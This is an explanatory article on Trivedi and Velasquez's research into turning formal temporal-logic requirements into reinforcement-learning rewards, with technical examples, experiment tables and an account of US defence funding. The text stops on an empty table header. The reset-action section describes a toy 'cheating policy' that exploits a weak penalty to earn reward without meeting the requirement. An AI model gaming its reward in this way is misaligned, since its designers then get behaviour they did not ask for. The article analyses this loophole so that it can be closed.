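# Ashutosh Trivedi and Alvaro Velasquez's joint work on reinforcement learning from formal specifications

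## What did Trivedi and Velasquez work on together, and why did US defence agencies want it?

Ashutosh Trivedi and Alvaro Velasquez are computer scientists at the University of Colorado Boulder who have published about a dozen papers together since 2022. Most of the papers concern reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. The reward is the agent's only source of information about what its designer wants. Somebody usually has to write it by hand, and a reward that looks sensible can encourage the wrong behaviour. In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, which Trivedi and Velasquez co-wrote, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025) describe writing rewards by hand as "often tedious and error-prone". They propose that the designer state the requirement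 in a formal language and let an algorithm derive the reward from it. Most of the joint work follows this approach or studies what to do when nobody has stated the requirement.

Hand-written rewards can go wrong even in a simple task. Suppose a patrol robot works in a corridor with site A at the left end, a hall in the middle and site B at the right end. At each step it can go left, go right or wait, and it must keep visiting both sites forever. If the designer gives it a reward of 1 for every step it spends at a site, it does best by driving to A and staying there, and it never visits B. If the designer instead rewards only arrivals at a site, the robot can earn 1 every two steps by going back and forth between A and the hall, the same as it would earn by patrolling between A and B. The learner may settle on either behaviour.

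### From a corridor to a formal requirement

Researchers model such a setting as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action. The robot's MDP has three states: the hall, site A and site B. If its wheels slip one time in ten, choosing "right" in the hall takes the robot to B with probability 0.9 and leaves it in the hall with probability 0.1. The MDPs in the joint papers also have labels, which are simple facts that hold in each state. In the robot's MDP, the label is *a* at site A and *b* at site B, and the hall has none. Requirements refer to labels, not coordinates, so the same requirement can be used in another building.

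A policy is a rule that says which action to take, given the current state or the whole history so far. Because the robot's wheels slip, a policy determines the probability of each possible future, and so the probability that the requirement holds. RL searches for a good policy when the transition probabilities are unknown. Kazemi and colleagues use model-free methods, which never estimate those probabilities. Q-learning, the best-known of these methods, estimates the value of each action in each state and corrects its estimates after every step.

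"Worth" can mean either discounted reward or average reward. If r₁, r₂, r₃, … are the rewards at successive steps, the discounted reward is the expected value of r₁ + λr₂ + λ²r₃ + …, where λ is a number below 1, so later rewards count for less. The average reward is the long-run mean reward per step, which is the expected value of (r₁ + … + r_N)/N as N grows without limit.

Discounting is the usual choice because it keeps the infinite sum finite and helps the learning algorithms converge, but it also makes the agent short-sighted. At λ = 0.9, a reward fifty steps later counts for about half of one per cent of an immediate one, so in a long enough corridor site B would hardly matter. A designer can push λ towards 1, but Kazemi and colleagues point out that learning then slows down and may become unstable, and that nobody can say beforehand how close to 1 is close enough, because the answer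 depends on probabilities the agent does not know. The average reward does not discount later rewards. It suits continuing tasks, such as a patrol, which have no end and no reset. Much of RL's success has come in episodic tasks such as board games, where the agent can always start again. Learning algorithms for the average reward, however, converge only in environments with a suitable structure.

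Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a logic for statements about sequences over time. It extends "and", "or" and "not" with operators such as X (at the next step), U (until), F (eventually) and G (always). The formula GF *a* reads "always, eventually *a*", meaning that at every moment another visit to A is still to come. The robot's whole task, to visit A infinitely often and B infinitely often, is therefore GF *a* ∧ GF *b*. LTL formulas belong to a somewhat larger family, the omega-regular specifications, which are the requirements on infinite behaviour that a finite automaton can check. A standard example of an omega-regular requirement that LTL cannot express is "*a* holds at every second step, whatever happens in between".

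The checking automaton is usually a Büchi automaton. Some of its transitions are marked as accepting, and it accepts an infinite sequence of labels if some run takes accepting transitions infinitely often. The automaton for the patrol needs only two states. It stays in "A next" until it reads *a*, then moves to "B next", where it stays until it reads *b* and returns to "A next". This return is the accepting transition, and it happens infinitely often exactly when the robot visits both sites infinitely often.

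The automaton also gives the robot memory. In the hall, the right move depends on which site comes next, which the robot's position doesn't determine. A robot that tossed a coin in the hall would satisfy the requirement with probability one, but it would waste half its trips. Running the environment and the automaton side by side creates a larger MDP, called the product. The patrol's product has 3 × 2 = 6 states, including "in the hall, A next" and "in the hall, B next", so a policy can choose the right move from the current product state alone. In the original corridor, this is a policy with one bit of memory. *Controller Synthesis for Omega-Regular and Steady-State Specifications* (Velasquez, Trivedi and colleagues, 2021) uses the automaton's states as the policy's memory in the same way.

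The last ingredient is the reward machine, a finite automaton that reads events and outputs rewards, so that reward can depend on history. Suppose the patrol automaton gives a reward of 1 on its accepting transition. Patrolling the full loop takes four steps if the wheels never slip, so the average reward is 1/4 per step. With the slipping wheels, it is 0.225. Rocking between A and the hall averages 0 in the long run, as does sitting at A, so the tie is broken. On the six-state product, the reward depends only on the current state and action, as ordinary RL algorithms require.

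This simple reward does not work for every requirement and every environment. Speed does not matter to whether a policy satisfies an omega-regular requirement: as Velasquez, Trivedi and colleagues observe, a policy that takes an accepting transition every ten steps is as good as one that takes it at every step. The reward, however, favours the faster policy. This is harmless in the corridor, but where the fast route might leave the robot stuck for good, the agent could choose speed over a higher probability of success. Kazemi and colleagues give a translation to average reward that avoids this problem for a particular class of requirements.

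A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible moves on the same label, and the right choice can depend on what happens later, which no controller can know. The joint papers on average reward therefore use automata that are "good for MDPs", meaning that in every MDP, the highest probability of an accepting run in the product equals the highest probability of satisfying the requirement in the original environment. Every omega-regular requirement has such an automaton, so this restriction doesn't limit which requirements a designer can express.

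### Two careers and the joint papers

Trivedi had worked on many of these techniques before the collaboration. In 2018 he and five co-authors, including Mateo Perez and Fabio Somenzi, who also co-wrote the average-reward papers, published *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez et al., 2018). They presented their method as the first model-free solution for omega-regular objectives. Earlier proposals had used Rabin automata, which accept a run if, for at least one pair of state sets, it visits the first set only finitely often and the second infinitely often. Hahn and colleagues instead translated the requirement into a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which is deterministic once it enters its accepting part. They then reduced satisfying the requirement with probability one to reaching a target with probability one, which off-the-shelf RL algorithms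 can handle. They also extended the method to maximising the probability of satisfying the requirement in an unknown environment.

According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, Velasquez received his doctorate from the University of Central Florida in 2018 and worked at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) from June of that year to July 2022, where he managed a portfolio of more than $30 million in machine intelligence. His own papers from those years cover two subjects that the joint work drew on: steady-state planning, which puts limits on the share of time a system spends in each state over the long run, and the use of automata to guide a learner with extra rewards. The first joint preprint, from June 2021, combines the steady-state limits with omega-regular requirements. It assumes that the transition probabilities are known and solves an integer linear program, so it involves no learning,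 and it could keep the Rabin automata that Hahn and colleagues had dropped.

A month later, *Learning Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Stochastic Reward Processes* (Velasquez, Beckus and colleagues, 2021) addressed the reverse problem, in which the agent receives rewards that depend on history and partly on chance, and the task is to recover the reward machine that generates them. Both preprints list Velasquez at AFRL and Trivedi at Boulder. Trivedi hosted a talk by Velasquez at Boulder in 2022.

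According to his CV, Velasquez became an assistant professor at Boulder in August 2022 and for the next three years was also a programme manager at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the US military. In August 2025, again according to the CV, he left DARPA and became chief executive of Neurosymbolic Intelligence, a company that is building a foundation model (a large model trained for many uses) for logistics. However, his faculty page, CU Boulder's *Alvaro Velasquez*, still describes him as a DARPA programme manager, and CU Boulder's *Welcoming Our New Faculty for Fall 2025* lists him as a new arrival. The CV is probably right about DARPA, since it gives an end date and lists new DARPA grants on which he is an investigator, which would be odd for a serving programme manager. The first Boulder course he lists dates from autumn 2025,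 so he may have held the post there for three years before taking it up in full.

The CV, which dates from early 2026, contains eleven peer-reviewed papers with Trivedi. By theme they are:

- turning omega-regular requirements into average rewards (AAMAS 2022, with a fuller version in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2026)
- combining temporal requirements with limits on long-run behaviour (AAMAS 2022, with a journal version in 2024)
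- learning the requirement or the reward from experience: probabilistic reward machines and grammatical inference (two papers at ICAPS 2022), LTL formulas from observed behaviour (AAMAS 2023), and regular languages from noisy answers (ICLR 2026)
- RL for systems made of many parts (AAAI 2024)
- verifying neural networks with geometric shapes called octatopes and hexatopes (*Formal Methods* 2023, with a journal version in 2024)

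Trivedi and Velasquez co-authored eleven papers in this line of work, plus a 2024 preprint on learning automata. Velasquez is first author of two of the eleven and Trivedi of none. Milad Kazemi is first author of three and Taylor Dohmen of two, and credit for those results belongs to their teams.

### The defence interest

A robot that learned its patrol by trial and error may have visited B a thousand times, but that record is its owner's only reason to expect it to go there again. This is the problem behind the phrase "assured autonomy", which means that autonomous systems should come with evidence that they will behave as required. A reward derived from a formal requirement, together with a proof that learning converges to the best policy, provides such evidence to the extent that the proof's assumptions hold in the field.

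The Air Force was paying for work on this problem before the collaboration began. Velasquez lists himself as principal investigator on four grants from AFRL and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research (AFOSR), which supports basic research.

| Fiscal year | Funder | Title | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | AFRL | Verifiable Reinforcement Learning for Trustworthy Autonomy | $38,000 |
| 2020 | AFOSR | Verifiable Reinforcement Learning with Testing for Assured Autonomy | $50,000 |
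| 2020–2022 | AFOSR | Verifiable Interactive Planning | $420,000 |
| 2021 | AFRL | Explainable Autonomy via Learned Automaton Representations | $40,000 |

The awards total $548,000, a modest sum by defence standards. Their titles almost summarise the joint papers. The 2021 title is especially close to the July 2021 preprint on probabilistic reward machines, which suggests using a learned machine to explain what a policy does. But the preprint has no funding acknowledgement, and a similar title is weak evidence of who funded it.

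The joint papers that name their funders list only civilian ones. *Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2023), on training a controller for each part of a large system separately, acknowledges the US National Science Foundation, Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, the European Innovation Council and the European Research Council. The 2026 journal article on average reward lists the National Science Foundation, the two European councils and a Royal Society Wolfson award. The Air Force funded Velasquez's research on verifiable RL, and AFRL researchers helped write the early joint papers, but these acknowledgements give no reason to call the collaboration a defence project.

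DARPA's interest was broader and far better funded. Its programme on Assured Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) has a budget of $50 million for fiscal years 2023 to 2027. Neurosymbolic AI combines learned models such as neural networks with symbols, logic or automata. A simple example is a neural network trained on rewards from a reward machine. ANSR began under Sandeep Neema, and DARPA described Velasquez as "inheriting" it in a podcast notice (2022).

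DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) sets out the programme's aims. Some teams develop hybrid algorithms, others work on deriving evidence of correctness and quantifying the risks of a particular mission, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory tests the results. The work starts in gaming environments and ends three phases later with a live exercise in which a fully autonomous system carries out a reconnaissance mission. The University of Colorado Boulder is not among the institutions DARPA chose.

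In the same announcement, Velasquez describes trust as confidence in a system's ability "to perform an underspecified task". ANSR differs in this respect from most of the joint papers, which start from a precise specification. The formula GF *a* ∧ GF *b* specifies a task completely, and the resulting guarantees cover only that formula, whereas a commander who asks for "a picture of what is going on in this district" has not supplied a formula at all. The papers on learning requirements from experience come closer to that situation, but they still assume that a finite automaton or a formula exists to be learned.

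The second large programme grew out of Velasquez's own idea. In its 2022 podcast notice, DARPA reported that he next wanted to study the transfer of neurosymbolic knowledge, so that the military could make more use of what machines learn in simulation. Transfer from Imprecise and Abstract Models to Autonomous Technologies (TIAMAT) followed, with $51.1 million for fiscal years 2024 to 2027. As its name suggests, it concerns autonomous systems that train in crude simulations and must then work in the physical world. The same gap limits assurance, because a proof about the three-state corridor holds for a real robot only to the extent that the real building behaves like the model.

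DARPA has funded Velasquez's research since he left the agency. His CV lists two grants for fiscal years 2026 and 2027: $300,000 for a project that treats AI alignment as a problem of sequential decision-making, and a $125,000 share of a $340,000 project, led by Amrit Bedi, on keeping generative AI to its mission.

Velasquez's case for neurosymbolic methods goes beyond defence. In the abstract of a 2022 talk, on Stony Brook University's *Challenges and Opportunities in Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* page, he named data limits, robustness and trust as the weak points of learned decision-making. In *Neurosymbolic AI as an antithesis to scaling laws*, Velasquez, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) dispute the belief that progress comes from ever more data and computing power. According to the Center for Autonomy's *UT Austin Researchers Help Chart a Path to More Accessible, Brain-Inspired AI*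 (2025), they hold that a hybrid system can learn faster with far less of both. The strongest counterargument is the "bitter lesson" that the RL pioneer Richard Sutton drew in 2019, that general methods that exploit more computation have repeatedly overtaken methods with human knowledge built in. Large neural models have kept improving with scale since then. The 2025 article's eight authors include Neema but not Trivedi.

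## How can a formal requirement be turned into an average reward?

A reward of 1 for each accepting transition favours speed over certainty and can leave the learner trapped in one part of the product. In *Translating Omega-Regular Specifications to Average Objectives for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2022) dealt with both problems for one class of requirements and environments, mainly by adding a single extra action that carries a penalty. The 2026 journal article adds a second objective and covers a wider class of environments.

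### Learning in a single lifetime

Most earlier methods train in episodes, resetting the environment to its initial state after some number of steps so the agent can try again. This is easy in a simulator, but somebody would have to carry a real patrol robot back to the hall every few minutes. Episodes are also a poor match for the requirement, because GF *a* ∧ GF *b* concerns an infinite future and no finite episode can satisfy or violate it. In the continuing setting, the environment is never reset, so the agent must recover from its own mistakes.

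Discounting suits this setting poorly, partly because it favours the near future. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved that no translation from LTL into discounted rewards preserves the best policies in every environment unless it uses knowledge of the transition probabilities. Kazemi and colleagues argue that discounting also causes trouble in large problems, where a neural network replaces the table of values. The network cannot represent every policy, and under discounting there is often no representable policy that is clearly better than the rest.

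With the average reward there is no discount factor to choose, but learning then needs something else to make it converge. The team uses Differential Q-learning, an algorithm from Wan, Naik and Sutton (2020), in *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*. It keeps a table of values Q(s, u) for each state s and action u, and one further number, r̄, which estimates the best achievable average reward. After a step that brings reward r and leads to state s′, it computes the error

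δ = r − r̄ + max Q(s′, u′) − Q(s, u),

where the maximum is over the actions u′ available in s′. It then adds αδ to Q(s, u) and ηαδ to r̄, where α is a step size and η a positive constant. A step that turns out better than expected raises both estimates, and a disappointing one lowers them.

Wan and colleagues proved that, under five conditions, r̄ converges to the best average reward and the policy converges to an optimal one. The environment must be communicating, and the equation that defines the values must have only one solution, up to an added constant. During training, the step sizes must shrink at a suitable rate, the learner must update every state–action pair infinitely often, and it must not update some pairs vastly more often than others.

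An MDP is communicating if, for every pair of states, some policy leads from the first to the second with positive probability. The corridor is communicating. A building with a one-way door is not, and an agent with a single lifetime that goes through the door can never learn whether it should have stayed.

Learning takes place on the product, so the product must be communicating too, and it may not be even when the building has no one-way doors. For example, the requirement (FG *a*) ∨ (FG ¬*a*) means that the robot eventually stays at A forever or eventually stays away from A forever. The automaton has a start state and two accepting states, one for each half of the formula, and the agent chooses when to leave the start state and which accepting state to enter. Once it has chosen "A forever", the robot can still drive anywhere in the corridor, but it can never reach the part of the product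 for "never A". If it then leaves A, nothing it does afterwards will count as success.

### The reset action

The remedy leaves the automaton's states and transitions as they are and adds one action, which returns the automaton to its start state. The robot itself does not move; only the bookkeeping starts over. The resulting reward machine pays:

- 1 for an accepting transition
- c, a negative number, for a reset
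- 0 for everything else

The new product is communicating. Suppose the agent is in environment state s and automaton state q and needs to reach s′ and q′. Because the environment is communicating, the agent can reach the initial state s₀, whatever happens to the automaton on the way. There it resets the automaton, which puts the whole product in its initial state. The product contains only states reachable from its initial state, so the agent can then reach s′ and q′.

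If a reset reduces the reward too little, a policy can exploit it, as a small example shows. The example is not from the papers, but Kazemi and colleagues used its formula in 2022. A robot must eventually either stay on its charging pad forever or keep visiting site B: F(G *a* ∨ GF *b*), where *a* holds on the pad and *b* holds at B. The pad is faulty and pushes the robot off after one step. A round trip through B takes ten steps. A correct policy chooses the "B" branch of the automaton once and then repeats the trip forever, earning 1 every ten steps, an average of 0.1 per step.

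A cheating policy stays near the pad and repeats three steps. It drives onto the pad while choosing the "pad forever" branch, for a reward of 0. It spends one step on the pad, which counts as an accepting transition and earns 1. After the pad pushes it off, it resets and receives the penalty c. Its average reward is (1 + c)/3. At c = −0.1 this is 0.3, three times what the correct policy earns, although the robot never stays on the pad and never visits B. The cheating policy earns less than the correct one only when c is below −0.7.

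Kazemi and colleagues proved that some penalty always closes the loophole. Consider positional policies, which take one fixed action in each product state. Suppose such a policy resets with long-run frequency p and takes accepting transitions with frequency q. The two frequencies cannot add up to more than 1, so

average reward = pc + q ≤ pc + (1 − p).

There are only finitely many positional policies, so the reset frequency p of those that keep resetting has a positive lower bound, p_min. If c is below −1/p_min, then pc is below −1 and the average reward is below −p, which is negative. A policy that eventually stops resetting earns an average of at least 0, so endless resetting cannot be optimal.

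The bound is sufficient but much stricter than necessary. The cheating robot resets every third step, so p_min is at most 1/3 and the proof requires a penalty below −3, though −0.7 would be enough. A bigger problem is that the right penalty depends on the environment, which the agent does not know. If the pad held the robot for 100 steps before pushing it off, the cheat would average (100 + c)/102, and c would have to be below −89.8. In practice the designer tunes c. Choosing an enormous penalty to be safe would probably cause problems too, since a learner that explores at random will sometimes reset by accident and distort its estimates.

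### Where absolute liveness comes in

With a suitable penalty, an optimal policy resets only finitely often. If its average reward is positive, it also keeps taking accepting transitions forever. The automaton therefore accepts the part of the run after the last reset, but the requirement applies to the whole run, including what the robot did before that reset.

This is why the method is limited to absolute liveness. A requirement has this property if at least one sequence satisfies it and if adding any finite history to the front of a satisfying sequence gives another satisfying sequence. An LTL formula φ has it when φ is satisfiable and equivalent to F φ. The formulas F *a*, GF *a* and FG *a* qualify, and so does the patrol. The formula *a* ∨ F *b* ("*a* now, or *b* eventually") does not, because a sequence that starts with *a* and never contains *b* satisfies it, but no longer does if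 a step with neither *a* nor *b* is added to the front. If the part of a sequence after the last reset satisfies an absolute liveness requirement, so does the whole sequence. The average reward does not depend on any finite beginning either, since even a million bad steps at the start do not change a long-run mean.

The communicating assumption also removes the conflict between visiting a state often and being certain to keep visiting it. Suppose an agent must visit *b* infinitely often (GF *b*) and must choose once between two routes. The first leads with probability 0.9 to a place where *b* holds at every step, and with probability 0.1 to a pit that the agent cannot leave and where *b* never holds. The second always leads to a place where *b* holds every tenth step. With a reward of 1 per visit, the expected average reward is 0.9 for the first route and 0.1 for the second, so the agent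 takes the first, although only the second is certain to meet the requirement. Alur and colleagues used an environment of this kind to prove that no reward machine that reads only the labels can translate GF *b* into average reward for all MDPs. A communicating MDP has no such pit, so the best probability of satisfying an absolute liveness requirement is either 0 or 1, and a policy that maximises the average reward attains it.

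The theorem covers only positional policies. For FG *a*, an agent could see *a* once and reset, see it twice and reset, see it three times and reset, and so on. The resets become so rare that the agent's average reward equals that of staying at *a* forever, but they never stop. Such a policy needs unlimited memory, so a table-based learner, which outputs positional policies, will not produce it.

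In 2026 the team relaxed the assumption to weakly communicating MDPs, in which a communicating core may have other states around it that the agent eventually leaves for good. Wan and Sutton had already extended the convergence proof for Differential Q-learning to such environments in *On Convergence of Average-Reward Off-Policy Control Algorithms in Weakly Communicating MDPs* (2022). Under the weaker assumption, the method covers a narrower class of requirements, called fairness, whose truth does not change when a finite history is added or deleted. GF *a* belongs to this class but F *a* does not, because if *a* holds only in a state outside the core, whether F *a* is satisfied depends on what the robot does before it enters the core.

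### Adding a second reward

A patrol robot may also have another aim, such as saving its battery. The 2026 article gives the formal requirement strict priority. Among the policies that satisfy it with the highest probability, the agent should find the one with the highest average of a second reward.

An exact optimum can require infinite memory. For example, a robot moves between two states, x and y, and must satisfy GF *a*, where *a* holds only at y. It earns 1 for each step it stays at x and 0 for every other move. Staying at x forever earns the maximum average of 1 but violates the requirement. A robot that repeatedly stays at x for k steps, goes to y and returns satisfies the requirement and averages k/(k + 2). It needs k to be at least 198 to come within 0.01 of the maximum, and no fixed k reaches 1. A robot that stays at x longer after each visit to y does reach 1, but it must count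 to ever larger numbers. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example with a discounted second reward, where no policy reaches the optimum because each visit to the required state loses reward that later steps cannot make up.

The team's solution is a reward machine with two layers, which are copies of the same automaton distinguished by one extra bit. In the first layer, the agent collects the second reward. At each step, with a small probability β, the machine moves to the second layer, where rewards are reduced so much that the best step is worse than the worst step in the first. The agent returns to the first layer by taking an accepting transition. It can also return at once by incurring a penalty, and another kind of reset restarts the automaton. The agent therefore spends most of its time collecting the second reward, but at random moments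 it has to make progress on the requirement before it can continue.

Kazemi and colleagues proved that, for any tolerance, if β is small enough and the penalty is then made severe enough, every optimal positional policy satisfies the requirement with the highest possible probability and earns a second reward within that tolerance of the best. The designer can reach the exact optimum by letting β shrink towards 0 as the learned policy runs, but this again requires unlimited memory. They believe they are the first to combine omega-regular requirements with average rewards in this order of priority. But *Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints* (2018) had treated a closely related problem, so their claim is safest if limited to model-free learning.

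### The experiments

The team tested the single-objective method on ten problems with 4 to 2,592 environment states. They used *Mungojerrie* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2021), a tool for testing reward schemes on finite models. Its model checker computes the exact probability that a learned policy satisfies the requirement. The team compared their method with two that use discounting: a 2018 method by Hahn and colleagues, and a 2020 method by Bozkurt, Wang, Zavlanos and Pajic in which the discount factor changes with the state.

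The first experiment allowed no episodic resets. For each method and problem, the team sampled 200 combinations of settings, such as the step size, exploration rate, discount factor and penalty, and trained for 10 million steps on each. They chose the ranges so that the rival methods could succeed with episodic resets. On many of the problems, all 200 of a rival's runs produced policies that satisfied the requirement with probability 0. On every problem, at least one combination of settings for the new method reached probability 1. This is good evidence that a product that is not communicating seriously harms learning in practice, but weaker evidence that the new method is easy to use. One success in 200 would be enough for this result, and a user without a model of the environment can't use a model checker to identify the successful run.

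In the second experiment, the team restored resets for the competing methods and tuned every method by hand for speed. The table gives learning times in seconds, averaged over five runs, and the new method's penalty c.

| Problem | States | Product states | New method | 2018 method | 2020 method | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adverse | 202 | 507 | 8.51 | 7.09 | 12.56 | −150 |
| frozenSmall | 16 | 64 | 0.99 | 20.23 | 9.88 | −1 |
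| frozenLarge | 64 | 256 | 4.07 | 3.88 | 8.79 | −1 |
| windy | 123 | 366 | 1.40 | 1.81 | 2.61 | −1 |
| windyStoch | 130 | 390 | 2.97 | 3.91 | 2.53 | −1 |
| grid5x5 | 25 | 100 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 1.02 | −1 |
| ishift | 4 | 29 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −1 |
| doublegrid | 1,296 | 5,183 | 16.43 | 3.45 | 3.09 | −2 |
| busyRingMC2 | 72 | 288 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −1 |
| busyRingMC4 | 2,592 | 15,426 | 6.08 | 3.94 | 2.33 | −1 |

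Kazemi and colleagues call their method competitive, which is fair given that the agent had to learn without resets. The method was the fastest on three problems and tied on a fourth, but it was the slowest of the three methods on the two largest products, and on doublegrid it took about five times as long as either rival. This suggests it may scale poorly, though two cases are too few to establish a trend.

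The default penalty of c = −1 never meets the proved bound of −1/p_min, which is always below −1 because p_min is below 1. The model checker nevertheless confirmed that the learned policies were optimal. The penalty of −150 for "adverse" suggests that the default is not always enough.

The third experiment tested the two-layer machine on seven problems with 2 to 28 environment states and 8 to 896 product states. All the learned policies satisfied the requirement with probability 1, and training took less than two seconds per problem. On the two-state example, the second reward averaged 0.999, against an optimum of 1. On the other six problems, the optimum was 0 and the averages ranged from −0.100 to 0.004. The averages above the optimum must come from estimation error. The 0.999 probably came from a policy with a shrinking β, because the default β of 0.05 would interrupt the robot about once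 in twenty steps and keep its average near 0.91.

The experiments used only tabular learning, which stores a separate value for every product state and action. They therefore do not test the argument that discounting combines badly with neural networks, and the team lists function approximation as future work.

### "Never crash"

People most often want an autonomous system to meet a safety requirement, such as G ¬crash, "never crash". This is not an absolute liveness requirement, because a crash violates it even if the system drives carefully forever afterwards. Kazemi and colleagues point out that every satisfiable requirement φ has an absolute liveness substitute, F φ. For "never crash", the substitute is "eventually never crash", which a robot satisfies even if it crashes a thousand times before it stops crashing.

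The other assumptions limit the method further. In a communicating MDP, every state can be reached from every other, so the model cannot include a crash that destroys the robot. Convergence also requires the learner to try every action in every state infinitely often, including actions that lead to crashes. The method therefore suits patrols and other unending tasks where mistakes are recoverable, but a separate mechanism has to handle collision avoidance.

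One candidate is a shield, a component that blocks actions that would break a formal requirement. In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) describe shielding as widely used but note that classical shields rely on fixed specifications and hand-made abstractions of the environment. A designer could use a shield for "never crash" and the average reward for the patrol. The environment would then have to remain communicating without the blocked actions, and someone would have to know enough about the environment to build the shield.

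### Translating every omega-regular requirement

Alur and colleagues had left open whether reward machines with average rewards could translate all of LTL if they read the environment's states and actions as well as the labels. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* that they can. Their translation covers every omega-regular requirement, including "never crash", and works in every finite MDP, communicating or not.

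The main difference is in what the machine rewards. It identifies small regions of the product where the agent can satisfy the requirement by circulating forever, taking one prescribed action in each state. It gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent spends in such a region following the prescribed actions, and 0 for every other step. A run that settles in a region averages 1 however slowly it goes round, and any other run averages 0. The expected average reward therefore equals the probability of settling in such a region, so the agent has no reason to accept a lower probability for the sake of speed.

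To find these regions, the machine needs a list of the possible transitions. If nobody can supply one, the machine records every transition the agent has seen and revises its regions after each new transition. This makes the machine exponentially large, since with 20 possible transitions there are already about a million sets it might have to record. The reset machine, by contrast, has the same number of states as the automaton.

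The learning results also rest on different assumptions. Le and colleagues assume a simulator and solve a series of discounted problems, with the discount factor rising towards 1 and the permitted error falling towards 0. They proved that this yields optimal policies in the limit, but gave no bound on how long it takes, and for general requirements none is possible without further knowledge of the environment. Kazemi and colleagues need no simulator or restarts, but they assume a communicating environment, an absolute liveness requirement and a suitable c. Le and colleagues' theorem is more general, but only the reset machine has been built and tested.

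Later work has sought more informative guarantees about the course of learning. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, bound how far an LTL learner is from the best behaviour after a finite number of episodes, if the learner knows a minimum transition probability. Soudjani also co-wrote the average-reward papers. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, object that Le and colleagues' approach has no implementation and gives no insight into when optimal policies appear. Their algorithm instead learns to reach a target without using rewards, and all omega-regular requirements reduce to this problem. It must estimate a model of the environment, and it guesses the smallest transition probability, halving the guess at each stage. With probability one, it outputs only optimal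 policies from some stage on.

Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, removed the need for a model. They criticise earlier discounted model-free translations for being correct only beyond a threshold that depends on the unknown probabilities. The same criticism applies equally to the reset penalty. Their own algorithm has no such parameter, but it requires an environment in which the agent cannot wander forever without reaching a final state. A communicating product is the extreme opposite, and the standard conversion collapses it into a single state. Collapsing it requires knowing which transitions are possible, so for a patrol most of the difficulty would move into the conversion.

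Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), three of Le's co-authors and co-workers, returned to average rewards with a form of safety included in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*. They maximise the probability of visiting one set of states infinitely often while keeping the probability of a second condition above a chosen level. The second condition can be that the agent never enters a forbidden set, which is much closer to "never crash" than the eventual version is. Their algorithm needs a simulator that can sample any state and action, and a known lower bound p on certain transition probabilities. They also proved that the number of samples any algorithm needs in this setting must grow in proportion to 1/p, so these requirements take many samples to learn when transitions are rare.

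## How can the requirement be learned when nobody has written it down?

A requirement can be translated into rewards only once somebody has stated it, and often nobody has. The guards at a warehouse may follow a patrol routine that they never wrote down, and a simulator may award points by a rule that its users cannot see. Trivedi, Velasquez and their co-authors have tried to recover such requirements from the rewards an agent earns, from the behaviour of an expert, and from a language model's answers. The work on rewards and on language models builds on L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987.

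### Learning an automaton by asking questions

L* learns a deterministic finite automaton (DFA), which reads a finite word symbol by symbol and accepts or rejects it. The learner asks a teacher two kinds of question. In a membership query, it asks whether the hidden automaton accepts a particular word. In an equivalence query, it presents a complete candidate automaton and asks whether the candidate is correct. If it isn't, the teacher must supply a counterexample, a word that only one of the two automata accepts.

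Suppose the patrol robot succeeds once it has visited A and, at some later point, B. A word lists its visits in order, so *ab* and *bab* succeed and *ba* fails. L* keeps a table with beginnings of words as rows and endings as columns, and it treats two beginnings with identical rows as the same state. At first it knows only that the empty word, *a* and *b* all fail, so its first candidate has one state and rejects everything. The teacher returns the counterexample *ab*, and L* adds *a* and *ab* as rows. The empty word and *a* still look alike, because both fail. But adding *b* to them gives *b*, which fails, and *ab*, which succeeds, so they cannot be the same state. L* therefore adds *b* as a column:

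| Beginning | Followed by nothing | Followed by *b* |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | fails | fails |
| *a* | fails | succeeds |
| *ab* | succeeds | succeeds |

The three different rows become three states, which amount to "A still to come", "B still to come" and "done". This second candidate is correct, and L* found it with eleven membership queries and two equivalence queries. If the teacher always answers correctly, L* finds the smallest correct DFA, and the number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of states. But an agent in an unfamiliar building has no such teacher.

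### Learning from rewards

In *Active Grammatical Inference for Non-Markovian Planning* (2022), Topper, Atia and colleagues studied an agent that knows how its environment changes from state to state but not what earns a reward. The reward is 0 or 1 and depends on the history of labels. To answer a membership query, the agent finds a path that produces the queried labels and observes the reward. For *ab*, it searches for a route to A that passes only through unlabelled states, such as the hall, and then for a route from A to B with the same restriction.

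The team proved that this question becomes NP-complete if the agent must use a positional policy, so no known algorithm answers it efficiently in all cases. In the corridor, for example, producing *ab* requires going left from the hall and later right, which no positional policy can do. Topper and colleagues present the result as a difference between planning and popular forms of RL. The result does not apply to a learner that also tracks how much of the query it has completed.

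To answer an equivalence query, the agent tries every word of up to five labels and compares the reward with the candidate's prediction. If it finds no mismatch, it plans with the candidate and keeps looking for longer counterexamples as it acts. The team compared this method with two RL methods that are not given the transition probabilities: JIRP, which fits a reward machine to stored experience, and AFRAI, which also uses L*. The table shows how often each method learned exactly the right automaton.

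| Task | Topper and colleagues | JIRP | AFRAI |
|---|---|---|---|
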